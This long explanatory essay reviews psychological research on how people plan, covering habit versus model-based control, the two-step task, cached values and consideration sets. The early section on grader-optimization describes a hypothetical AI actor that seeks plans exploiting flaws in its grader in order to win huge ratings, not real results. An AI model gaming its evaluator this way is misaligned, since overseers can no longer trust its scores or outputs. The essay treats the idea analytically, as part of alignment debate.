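# How people plan: habit, decomposition and selective evaluation, and whether AI agents plan the same way

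## What does it mean to plan, and to exploit one's own evaluation of a plan?

Planning means considering actions before carrying them out. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study it, and all face the same difficulty that almost any real problem has far more possible courses of action than a person or computer could examine. People still plan journeys, dinners and careers, usually fairly well. They act from habit much of the time, break large problems into parts, and examine only a few of the possibilities that remain.

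Every planner has to judge plans, and any judgement can err. A newer question, from the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, is whether a planner that gets better at finding plans it rates highly also gets better at finding plans it overrates. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people do not go looking for plans they would overrate and that AI systems need not do so either. The computer engineer Wei Dai and others disagreed. Part of their disagreement is about how people plan, and there is a good deal of psychological evidence on that.

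### The decision tree

A plan is a sequence of actions that someone considers before carrying it out. It may leave most of the steps open, as in "fly to Lisbon on Friday, find a room near the river, see about the rest." *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, defines planning more strictly, as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Under this definition, a planner has to predict what would happen and judge how good it would be, and can get either wrong.

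Researchers usually represent the possibilities as a decision tree. Each point in the tree stands for a situation, and each branch leading out of it stands for an action available there. Suppose that someone has four options at each of ten steps. After one step there are 4 possible sequences, after two there are 16, after three 64, and after ten

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

Checking them all at one second per sequence would take about twelve days nonstop. In general, K options at each of N steps give K^N sequences.

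The depth of the tree is the number of steps ahead, and its breadth is the number of options at each step. In the long run, the tree grows faster with depth than with breadth, because the number of steps is the exponent. In the example, doubling the options from four to eight gives about 1.07 billion sequences, while doubling the steps from ten to twenty gives about 1.1 trillion, which would take roughly 35,000 years to check at the same pace.

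Chess is the standard illustration, because a player has about thirty possible moves and the opponent has about as many replies, so a single exchange allows around 900 continuations. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that planning a route or preparing a meal presents the same problem. Checking every sequence works only on very small trees. One of their examples has three choices between two buttons, which makes eight sequences, and each press wins or loses some amount. Adding up all eight totals by hand shows that two sequences tie for best, at a net loss of 20. With ten presses, there would be 1,024 totals to add up.

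A planner who cannot check everything has to decide what to check. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, use the example of planning a holiday, which involves choosing a country, then a city, then restaurants and so on. Someone with twelve free evenings for reading guidebooks could spend one evening on each of twelve countries, but might not find out what makes any of them worth visiting. Spending all twelve evenings on two countries would leave time to learn about their cities and museums, but the best country might not be one of the two.

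Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote calculated how an idealized planner should divide a fixed number of looks among possible branches when it must assign them all before seeing any result. In general, it should explore a few branches deeply. Broad search is better only when good outcomes are rare and looks are few, and then only slightly. This result follows from the model's assumptions and doesn't establish how people search. Unlike the model's planner, someone planning a holiday can change course after reading one disappointing guidebook.

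The tree describes the problem, and people need not have anything like it in mind when they plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that some tasks may call for planning without any tree search, and they discuss ways of simplifying a problem before searching. The tree still gives a common measure for accounts of human planning, because each must explain how people choose one sequence from a million and which sequences they never consider.

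### The estimate and the outcome

To compare plans, a planner needs an estimate of how good each one is. That estimate is the planner's evaluation, and it is distinct from how good the plan turns out to be. We can measure both for holidays.

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 students through a spring-break trip. About two weeks beforehand, and again a few days before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip and how strongly they would feel various emotions. During the trip, a handheld computer prompted them at seven random moments a day to answer the same questions about how they felt at that moment. The students had predicted more enjoyment than they reported, by more than 0.6 standard deviations. They had also predicted more irritation, worry and other unpleasant feelings than they reported, so their mistake was less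 that they were too optimistic than that they expected to feel everything more strongly. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people imagining a holiday leave out the long neutral stretches between the memorable moments.

Going on the trip did not fully correct the students' estimate. Afterwards they remembered the break as more enjoyable than they had reported at the time, and this memory, rather than the reports, directly predicted whether they would want to take the same trip again. So an error in evaluation can outlast the experience that should have corrected it, and can carry over into the next choice. However, the students only rated their wish to repeat the trip and did not book another one.

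### Choosing by a score, being misled by it, and seeking it

Suppose a woman has one free week in May. She imagines a city break in Lisbon, a cabin in the hills and a sailing course, and scores them 7, 6 and 8 out of ten. She books the sailing course. She has used an evaluation to choose, as nearly everyone who compares options does. She wants a good week, and the scores help her find one. If a friend warns her that the sailing school cancels half its lessons, she lowers the 8 to a 5, books Lisbon, and is glad she heard in time.

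She may get no such warning. Each of her scores is a guess, and perhaps she scored the sailing course too high because she read about it on the first sunny evening of the year. By booking the trip with the highest score, she favours trips that she happens to have overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who chooses this way and takes the estimates at face value should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. This overestimate is called selection error here. Picking the highest of several imperfect guesses is enough to produce it, without any odd motive. Wirtz and colleagues' study of spring-break students doesn't establish whether selection error caused the gap they found, because they collected no ratings of trips that the students had turned down, and a general tendency to expect strong feelings would produce the same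 gap.

Now suppose the woman wants to find the trip that she would score highest, whatever the week itself is like. She has noticed that she cannot resist photographs of empty beaches and that she rates everything higher after a glass of wine. Someone who wanted a good week would allow for both weaknesses, but she uses them by pouring the wine and looking for the emptiest beaches. She would rather not learn that a motorway runs behind the dunes, because the score would fall. She is exploiting her own evaluation, which means searching for plans because they score well in her own judgement, even if they do so only because that judgement is wrong.

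Selection error and exploitation can both lead the woman to book an overrated trip, so an observer who saw only the booking could not tell which had occurred. The difference appears when she discovers a flaw in her judgement and either corrects it or exploits it. Selection error can be the larger problem, because it tends to grow with the number of options compared. A person who honestly rates ten thousand trips may end up more disappointed than one who exploits a flaw in her judgement when choosing among three.

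### Grader-optimization

Turner drew this distinction in two essays about the design of AI systems, the first written with Garrett Baker. The essays criticize proposals in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, rates them. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would yield, and train an actor to want high ratings. Turner argues that this actor wants ratings rather than diamonds, so a plan that exploits an error in the grader to get an enormous rating serves its aim better than a real plan for a diamond mine.

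He called this grader-optimization, meaning that the agent's main or only aim is to raise the output of some evaluation procedure. An agent that consults a grader to pursue some other goal does not qualify. The term describes what the trained agent wants, not how its designers trained it. For example, a trainer can reward an agent each time it touches a diamond without producing an agent that cares about the reward.

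The grader can be a hypothetical judgment, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after long thought, or a person's own sense of fun, rather than a device that someone could break into. In Turner's example, he is planning a day with his brother. If he thinks of five things they might do and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as most fun. He would then gladly accept a plan that tricked him into a high rating and led to a dull afternoon.

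By this definition, people who weigh a few plans, consult their gut feeling and choose the best are not grader-optimizers, and Turner said so explicitly. His critics question how much safer that makes them.

Turner explained the contrast with a thought experiment about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can change him in one of two ways. The first produces "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well. The second produces "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

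At first the boys act alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher. His mental model of her now gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher, so he works a little less and lingers at the gym. As he grows far more intelligent, he finds stranger flaws in the model. Perhaps scribbling a certain sequence on a blackboard while tilting his head at 63 degrees raises the modelled mother's rating from an 8 or a 9 to ten million. That gives evaluation-child a reason to scribble, but not value-child, because scribbling is not hard work.

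Value-child also evaluates plans, as Turner illustrates with a story about a morning at school. The boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through mathematics, which conflicts with his wish to work hard, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks away. He evaluates the plan, but his aim is to pay attention in class, not to have a plan he rates highly. Turner grants that value-child can still make terrible mistakes. The boy might overestimate the benefits of brain surgery and ask a friend to cure his distraction with a knife, but he would not have gone looking for that error in his evaluation.

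The two boys are invented examples that clarify a definition but don't show which boy real people resemble. Evaluation-child games his picture of someone else's judgement, whereas the woman with the free week games her own. Turner's definition covers both cases, but the question about humans is mostly about the second, in which the plan would fool the same person who is looking for it.

### Three plans at a time

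Turner based his view of how people plan partly on observing himself. Wei Dai had asked whether someone who rules out most plans in advance isn't still choosing the highest-rated plan among the rest. Turner answered that in most planning sessions he seems to consider three plans at most. He thinks planning depends mostly on what comes to mind in the first place, on learned habits of thought, and on quick judgements about what to think about next.

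This is one person's report on his own mind, and Turner's story about the schoolboy gives a reason to be cautious about it. The boy notices only that he is uncomfortable and wants to leave. He is unaware of the predictions and comparisons behind that feeling. If real minds work like this, a planner who remembers three plans may have dropped many others without noticing.

Experiments can provide better evidence about planning than memory does, but experimenters have to infer plans indirectly because planning is "inherently unobservable", as Kuperwajs and colleagues put it. They usually give people a problem whose whole decision tree the experimenter knows, record their choices, and compare those choices with the predictions of rival models. A planner who looks two steps ahead will fall into traps that a planner who looks five steps ahead avoids, so people's mistakes help indicate how far ahead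 they search. Experimenters can also count the options people name as they think of them.

The number of options a person compares is evidence about selection error, which can't grow much among three options, but it is much weaker evidence about motive. Someone who compares only three holidays may still have picked all three for their photographs.

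## When do people act from habit, and when do they think ahead?

Someone who catches the same bus to work every morning probably walks to the stop out of habit, without comparing plans. Researchers distinguish two ways of making such choices. Under model-free control, a person chooses using stored values learned from past rewards, without simulating consequences. Under model-based control, she uses a mental model of the world to simulate the consequences of her actions. This is planning in Kuperwajs and colleagues' strict sense of the word. Model-free control is quick because it doesn't use a decision tree, but the stored values may be out of date.

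### The same lunch, with and without looking ahead

A man starts a new job where he can eat in the canteen or walk to a noodle stall in the square. He has eaten in plenty of canteens and rates this one 5 out of 10. He has never tried the stall, so suppose its rating starts at 0. These ratings are cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an action has usually been. They don't reflect anything special about today.

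On his first day a colleague takes him to the stall, and the lunch is an 8. The gap between the reward he received, r, and the cached value, Q, is the reward-prediction error:

$$\delta = r - Q.$$

He then moves the cached value part of the way towards the new evidence,

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,\delta,$$

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Let it be 0.5. The error is 8, so the cached value rises from 0 to 4. The next day the colleague takes him again and lunch is another 8. The error is now only 4, and the value rises to 6, which is higher than the canteen's.

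On the third day it rains. The man knows that the stall opens on only about one wet day in four, but model-free control doesn't use this knowledge. The stall's cached value is 6 and the canteen's is 5, so he heads for the stall. If it is shut, the reward is 0, the error is −6, and the stall's cached value falls to 3. The next day is sunny and the stall is open, but he goes to the canteen because its value is now higher.

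Model-based control handles both days better. Looking one step ahead, he weighs each possible result by its probability:

$$Q(\text{stall, in rain}) = 0.25 \times 8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 2.$$

The canteen is still worth 5, so he stays indoors. When the sun returns, the stall is almost certain to be open, so its value is back to nearly 8 and he goes. He avoids the wasted trip only because he knows the stall's hours and thinks of them at the right moment.

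Cached values can also build up along a sequence of actions. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, give a general form of the error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and a′ is any action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that leaving by the back door earns no reward but leads to the square, where the best action has a cached value of 6. Without discounting (γ = 1), the error is 0 + 6 − 0 = 6, so the value of the back door rises from 0 to 3. After enough lunches, every turn on the way has its own value, and the man can follow the route without picturing the noodles.

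### Spoiling the reward

A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that persists for a time even when its outcome is no longer wanted. Psychologists look for habits with the devaluation test. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then makes the rat want the food less, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A rat that presses much less than before is taking into account what the lever used to bring, while one that presses as much as before is acting from habit. The experimenter withholds the food because a rat that tasted it again could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and would then press less even if it had been acting from habit.

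*Hierarchical Action Control* describes the usual account of how such habits form. At first the animal presses the lever to get the food. With training, the link between seeing the lever and pressing it grows stronger, until it outweighs the link between pressing and food.

Researchers often equate habit with model-free control, since neither adjusts immediately when the reward loses its value. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) raises a common criticism of this view, which is that model-free control stores an estimate of reward, called a cached value, while a habit in the traditional sense is only a link between a stimulus and a response.

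Experimenters have had trouble inducing habits in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to do so by overtraining, and all five failed. This weakens the case that repetition alone turns planning into habit in humans, as it seems to in rats. It doesn't show that people have no habits, because laboratory training is brief compared with years of commuting, and participants who have just learned that an outcome is now worthless are probably paying attention.

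The test also misses habits that agree with what the person wants. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, who puts the teabag in the pot, adds the water and pours without deciding on each step. She may still have decided deliberately to make tea. Her habit would show only if it conflicted with her aim, for instance if she reached for the teabags after offering a guest coffee.

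### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) presented a way to detect both habit and planning without spoiling anything. Seventeen adults played 201 rounds of a game. In each round they first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time (its common transition) and to a blue screen 30% of the time (its rare transition). B led mostly to blue and sometimes to pink. Each screen offered two more options, and the player's choice either paid money or did not. The four options' chances of paying drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning. They knew that each character's chances of leading to each screen would stay fixed.

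The telling rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose that a player values everything at 0.5, chooses A, lands unusually on blue and wins. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the option that paid rises to 0.7. Under model-free control, A gets the credit too and also rises to 0.7, while B stays at 0.5, so the player should choose A again. Under model-based control, the player asks which character is more likely to lead back to blue:

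$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

$$Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64$$

Now B is better, though the player has just won with A. The same reasoning applies to the other cases. The table shows which way the last round pushes the next first choice.

| Last round | Model-free control | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
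| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

On average, the players showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a choice that had won, and the kind of transition also affected their next choice, as it should for a planner. Of the 17 players, 14 showed a reliable effect of reward, 10 showed the planning pattern, and 7 showed both.

Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that blends the two values on every round:

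$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}.$$

The median weight w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. The model blends the values on every round, so a weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned on 39% of rounds. In the example above, this weight gives A a value of about 0.65 and B about 0.55, so the player would probably stick with A, but less firmly than under model-free control alone.

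The players did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity tracks reward-prediction errors. This activity reflected model-based predictions as well as cached values, though the researchers had expected only cached values. The model-based signal was stronger in players whose choices relied more on planning. Daw and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain combines the two kinds of evaluation more closely than the idea of two separate systems suggests.

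### What else could produce the mixture?

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare had planned to study how people learn habits, but they recount in an essay that their players' choices fitted neither kind of control. They concluded that the players had misunderstood the game, so they rewrote the instructions as a story, about either a magic carpet or a spaceship, that gave a reason for each rare transition. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports a median model-based weight of 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story. The median was 0.27 in an earlier study of 206 players who received abstract instructions.

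They also simulated players who planned on every round but with a wrong idea of the game. One simulated player learned a lot from rounds with a common transition (a learning rate of 0.8) and little from rounds with a rare one (0.2), as a person might if they thought rare transitions were flukes. After a common transition, a win makes this planner much more likely to repeat its choice, and a loss makes it much more likely to switch. After a rare transition, a win makes it slightly more likely to switch and a loss slightly more likely to repeat, which is the correct direction for any planner. Averaged over all rounds, it therefore repeats more after wins than after losses, which is the usual sign of model-free control. The standard analysis classified this pure planner as a mixture of model-based and model-free control.

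In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded that people with detailed instructions choose mainly by planning, with little if any simple model-free influence. In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the experiment and found that better instructions strengthened planning, but a model-free effect of reward remained. This effect grew under conditions that favoured links between stimulus and response, such as keeping each picture in a fixed place so that it always required the same key. Confusion about the rules probably explains much, but not all, of the apparent model-free control in the original task.

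Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that model-free strategies can also be mistaken for planning under certain conditions. For example, a player might learn the rule "if blue has been paying lately, press B" and so switch correctly after a rare win without simulating anything. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task for mice that addresses this problem. The experimenters occasionally swap the common and rare transitions, so a fixed rule of this sort stops working, while a planner can update the model and carry on. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that some small changes to the task's design can also mislead researchers, because simulated players without any model of the game then produce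 the pattern usually read as planning.

People may also see little point in planning in the two-step task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) found that planning earns no more than model-free control in the original version, so a low planning weight is weak evidence of what a player could do if planning earned more. A 2025 study, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, supports this conclusion. Patients with damage to a region behind the forehead planned less deeply than comparison groups in the board game four-in-a-row, but neither the patients nor the healthy participants showed any sign of model-based planning in a version of the two-step task.

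Some choices in the task fit neither kind of control. Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025), in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task*, reanalysed two datasets and described the choices better by adding two tendencies. People repeated what they had been doing over several rounds regardless of reward, and they favoured options they had not tried recently.

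Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, examined a large online sample that earlier researchers had used to link compulsive behaviour with weaker planning. People with higher scores for compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts more often switched after a common transition led to a win, which makes no sense under either habit or planning. Kastner and colleagues then simulated players who differed only in how often they switched this way, and fitted the usual model to their choices. In 86% of 50 simulated datasets, the fit showed a significant link between compulsivity and weaker planning, although the simulation included no such link.

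The finding that people use their knowledge of the transitions has held up fairly well, since the effect gets stronger when they understand the game. The claim that the rest of their behaviour comes from cached values is much less secure. Explaining the game with a better story can double the weight, so it can't be a fixed human trait.

### Who decides whether to think?

Arbitration is the process that determines whether people simulate outcomes or rely on cached values. Daw and others proposed that the less uncertain estimate gets more weight. After two lunches at the noodle stall, the man's cached value is unreliable and he would do better to think about the weather, but after two hundred lunches in a steady climate it is a good guide. Simulation also has errors, which accumulate as the imagined sequence gets longer. If this proposal is right, people should plan more in new or changing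 circumstances and rely on cached values in familiar, stable ones.

The alternative is to weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes. Say the canteen is worth 5 and a new café has a cached value of 4, but a moment's thought would reveal that the café is really worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. If it turns out to be 7, the man switches and gains 2 points, and if it is 1 he loses nothing by having thought about it. On average, thinking gains him

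$$0.5 \times (7-5) + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.$$

If the café could only be worth 3.5 or 4.5, thinking would gain him nothing, because he would choose the canteen either way.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, built this comparison into a model of planning. They calculated what a person gives up by simulating one more step as the time it takes multiplied by the average reward the person could be earning meanwhile. Someone who could earn 2 points a minute gives up about 0.7 points by thinking about the café for twenty seconds, which is worthwhile. At 6 points a minute, they would give up 2 points, which is not worthwhile. In the simulations, planning gave way to habit with training, because cached values became more certain and further thought became less likely to change the choice. The rule can therefore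 reproduce a known pattern, though people may reach the same result by a cruder method.

People plan more when experimenters raise the stakes, but only in versions of the task where planning earns more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn from experience when to plan more, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between habit and planning.

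People can plan before the moment of choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people also simulate when they receive a reward and during rests between rounds. They describe a proposal that these simulations can update cached values, as real outcomes do. The man with the noodles might imagine on Sunday that he walks to the square in the rain and finds the stall shut. If that lowered the cached value of going out in the rain, he could make the right choice on Monday without thinking. An observer who saw only that quick choice couldn't tell that it came from earlier planning.

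### Planning until habit takes over

Someone who starts to plan also has to stop somewhere, usually long before the consequences run out. Under the plan-until-habit scheme, a person simulates a limited number of steps and uses a cached value for everything beyond them. If she looks k steps ahead, the value of a plan is

$$V = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V_{\text{cached}}(s_k),$$

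where r₁ to r_k are the rewards she foresees and s_k is the situation in which her simulation stops. When results are uncertain, she averages over them, as in the lunch example. With k = 0 the formula reduces to model-free control, and as k grows it approaches full planning.

Suppose a visitor to Lisbon has a free afternoon and plans it by looking two steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9. She could walk through the old town (worth 2) to a viewpoint (worth 3) and end up by the river, where her evenings have usually been worth 10. Or she could visit a museum (5) and a café (4) and end up near her hotel, where evenings have been worth 5.

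$$V(\text{old town}) = 2 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 10 = 12.8$$

$$V(\text{museum}) = 5 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.81 \times 5 = 12.65$$

She chooses the old town by a small margin. If she had pruned both plans after two steps and counted nothing beyond, she would have chosen the museum, which would have scored 8.6 to the old town's 4.7.

Her choice now depends on the cached value of an evening at the riverside, which she hasn't checked. Suppose a private party has taken over the riverside tonight, so the evening there would be worth only 6. The old town would then be worth about 9.6 and the museum would be clearly better, but she didn't simulate far enough to find this out. Planning reduces her reliance on cached values but doesn't end it, and discounting shrinks the error only a little at this depth. A wider search could even increase the error, because selection error would favour endpoints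 whose cached values are too high.

Keramati and colleagues tested whether people plan in this way and whether they look less far ahead when hurried. They added a stage to the two-step task. A first choice led to one of two middle states, and a second choice led to one of four final states. At both steps, one transition was common (70%) and the other was rare (30%). Only one final state held a point at any time, and the point moved about every five rounds. Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds.

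Suppose a player chooses A, makes a common transition and then a rare one, and finds the point. A player who plans all the way switches to B because she knows the other middle state leads more reliably to that final state. A player who looks one step ahead and then uses cached values repeats A, because the middle state she passed through has just gained value and A usually leads there. A purely model-free player also repeats A. After a rare first transition, however, the player looking one step ahead would switch, while the model-free player would still repeat.

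In both groups, the model that best explained the first choices combined full planning with plan-until-habit, without pure model-free control. Players with two seconds used more full planning, while those with 0.7 seconds relied more on plan-until-habit, although in the direct comparison of choices this difference appeared only after rounds they had won. Within each group, people who relied more on plan-until-habit at the first choice also relied more on cached values at the second.

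This is the best direct evidence for the scheme in people, but it comes from thirty young adults. The hurried group also played 500 rounds while the other group played 350, so extra practice may have strengthened the hurried group's cached values and contributed to the difference. As in the two-step task this one is based on, players with a wrong model of the transitions could also produce misleading patterns.

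The hurried players still showed signs of planning all the way to the final states. This is surprising because Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings of a step-by-step simulation that takes about 0.8 seconds per state, longer than these players had for a whole response. Other recordings show faster sequences, with 0.04 to 0.2 seconds between steps, but nobody yet knows whether the fast and slow processes serve different functions. The players may have used the fast process or done some of their planning between rounds.

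## How do a few options come to mind out of thousands?

Simulating consequences takes time, so a person can do it for only a handful of actions. Someone deciding what to cook tonight may know hundreds of dishes, but she probably compares only the three or four that come to mind. These dishes are called her consideration set, and she can't choose one outside it, however good it would have been.

She can't build this set by evaluating every dish and keeping the best few, because the set is supposed to save her that work. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that she uses cached values instead. Recalling how good a dish has usually been takes almost no effort, so dishes with high cached values come to mind first. She then evaluates only those dishes for this particular evening, and drops the steak because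 her guest is vegetarian. In the plan-until-habit scheme, cached values estimate the value of whatever comes after a simulation ends. Here they also help determine which simulations she runs.

### What a short list saves

Morris and colleagues tested the efficiency of this arrangement with simulated agents. Each agent has 1,000 possible actions and a budget of 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values is free, evaluating an action for the present situation costs 1 unit, and carrying an action out costs 25. An agent that evaluates everything spends 1,000 units on thought and can act once. An agent that simply takes the action with the highest cached value can act 41 times. In between, an agent that evaluates the K actions with the highest cached values can act

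$$\frac{1025}{25+K}$$

times, each time choosing the best of its K candidates.

The best K depends on how well cached values predict present ones. Suppose both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and values are measured in standard deviations above the average action. The approximate results are as follows.

| Actions evaluated before each choice | Times the agent can act | Average value of the chosen action | Total value |
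|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| 5 | 34.2 | 2.44 | 83 |
| 12 | 27.7 | 2.72 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

Evaluating five candidates makes each choice much better and reduces the number of actions taken by only about seven. Going from five to twelve improves each choice further, but not enough to make up for the extra time. The candidates also have to be the right ones, because choosing among five random actions would give a total of only about 40, which is worse than not thinking at all.

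Morris and colleagues tried correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the best set size was always between 2 and 12. With a correlation of 1, the action with the highest cached value is always the best one, so evaluation wastes time. Evaluation also isn't worthwhile when acting is very quick and cached values are fairly accurate. When there are only 20 possible actions and each takes a long time to carry out, evaluating all of them is nearly as good as evaluating a short list.

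The simulated agents make the same kind of choice repeatedly, so the results don't apply to decisions people make once in their lives, such as where to go to university. The agents also evaluate their options without error, whereas people make mistakes, so considering more options would increase people's selection error as well as take more time.

### Dinner after dental surgery

To test whether people use cached values this way, the researchers created a situation in which people's usual favourites would be poor choices. They asked participants to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind, up to eight, including any they had rejected at once. They then rated each food from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it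 in general and on how suitable it would be after the surgery.

The analysis covered 185 people. Ratings of general liking and suitability were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so the researchers could separate their effects. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint in general liking and 13% were below it. In suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below. People thought of many foods they liked but could not sensibly eat that night. Of the foods they finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint in suitability and only 3% were below.

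The researchers wanted the probability that a food would come to mind given its ratings, but they had ratings only for foods that had already come to mind. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{in mind} \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{in mind})\,P(\text{in mind})}{P(\text{ratings})}.$$

If each combination of high and low ratings is equally common among all possible foods, the denominator is constant. The share of listed foods with a given combination then shows how readily such foods come to mind, relative to others. On this assumption, general liking had a regression weight of 0.26 in predicting which foods came to mind, and suitability had a weight of 0.085. In predicting which of these foods people chose, suitability had a weight of 3.3 and liking had a weight of −0.20, which was not clearly different from zero. (The two pairs of weights come from different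 kinds of regression, so only the comparison within each pair is meaningful.)

The assumption is questionable, because people may know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike. Sampling at random from memory would then also produce mostly liked dishes. Suitability also had some effect on what came to mind, perhaps because people can search their memory directly for something dry or crisp.

### How many options, and how would anyone know?

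People in these experiments typically reported considering two to four options. In a pilot study with 599 recruits, who could ask for any meal they wanted, the average was 3.7. People with more time reported more foods, roughly one more for every 28 extra seconds. These counts are close to Turner's impression that he considers three plans at most, although choosing a dinner in under half a minute is a much smaller task than planning a career.

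All these numbers come from people's memories of their own thoughts. Morris and colleagues asked afterwards because asking people to think aloud might have changed how they decided. But people may forget an option that they rejected in a fraction of a second, or list one that occurred to them only when they saw the empty boxes. They may also be more likely to remember thinking of a favourite food, which would exaggerate the effect of liking. People reported more options with more time, which suggests that the reports track something real but doesn't rule out these errors.

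Watching people choose avoids relying on their memory, but it shows only what they look at. *A Perspective on Consumers 3.0* cites a classic study in which shoppers choosing a laundry detergent examined 1.4 packages on average, and only 11% examined more than two. Some may have compared other brands in their heads without touching them.

### Months of the year and the worst possible meal

The other eight experiments addressed several of these doubts. In one, people planned a meal for a friend whose tastes and allergies determined what was suitable, and the pattern was the same as in the dinner study. In another, people also reported how often they ate each food. General liking predicted which foods came to mind much better than frequency did, with a weight of 0.13 for liking and 0.047 for frequency.

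The researchers then replaced foods with the twelve months, so that they knew every possible option and could set the cached values themselves. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth, from 1 to 12, by making 132 choices between pairs of months. The researchers assigned the points at random for each person. They then told participants that the points no longer mattered and gave them 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. (May is the best answer.) Finally, they asked participants whether each month had come to mind.

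Months that had been worth more points came to mind slightly more often. In the first of these experiments, each additional point raised a month's odds of coming to mind by about 3%. After a month came to mind, its old points had no detectable influence on whether people chose it. A preregistered replication found the same thing. In a third version, people had chosen some months about 13 times during training and others of equal value about 6 times. There was no clear difference in how often these two sets of months came to mind.

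When the researchers pooled these experiments, the worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, so people may remember extremes as well as good options. The most valuable months in the training were also the furthest from zero, which might itself have brought them to mind. To test this, a larger experiment with 1,787 people compared months that earned points with months that lost them. If only distance from zero mattered, the months that lost the most points should have come to mind most often in the second group, but they didn't. High value had a clear effect among gains but no detectable effect among losses. The evidence for cached values is therefore better when people have learned which options are rewarding than when they have learned which to avoid.

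The last two experiments asked for the worst option. People who tried to name the meal they would least want often thought of meals they liked. This happened over six times as often as people looking for the best meal thought of ones they disliked. The pattern for months was similar but less certain, because the researchers collected data twice and only one set gave a significant result. If value were an ordinary search term, like the price of a car, people should be able to search for low values as easily as high ones. It seems they can't easily stop good options from coming to mind, even when these are useless.

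The nine experiments are good evidence that past value affects which options people consider, separately from how they choose among them. The experiments with months provide the best evidence of cause, but also suggest that the effect can be weak. The food studies found much larger differences, though these may partly come from what people know how to cook.

### Skilled people's first ideas

If experience supplies the options, people with a lot of relevant experience should think of good ones early. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted in more than one way. At 127 of them, the commander recognized the situation as a familiar type and did what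 usually works for that type. Commanders compared options at only 18 points, fewer than 12%.

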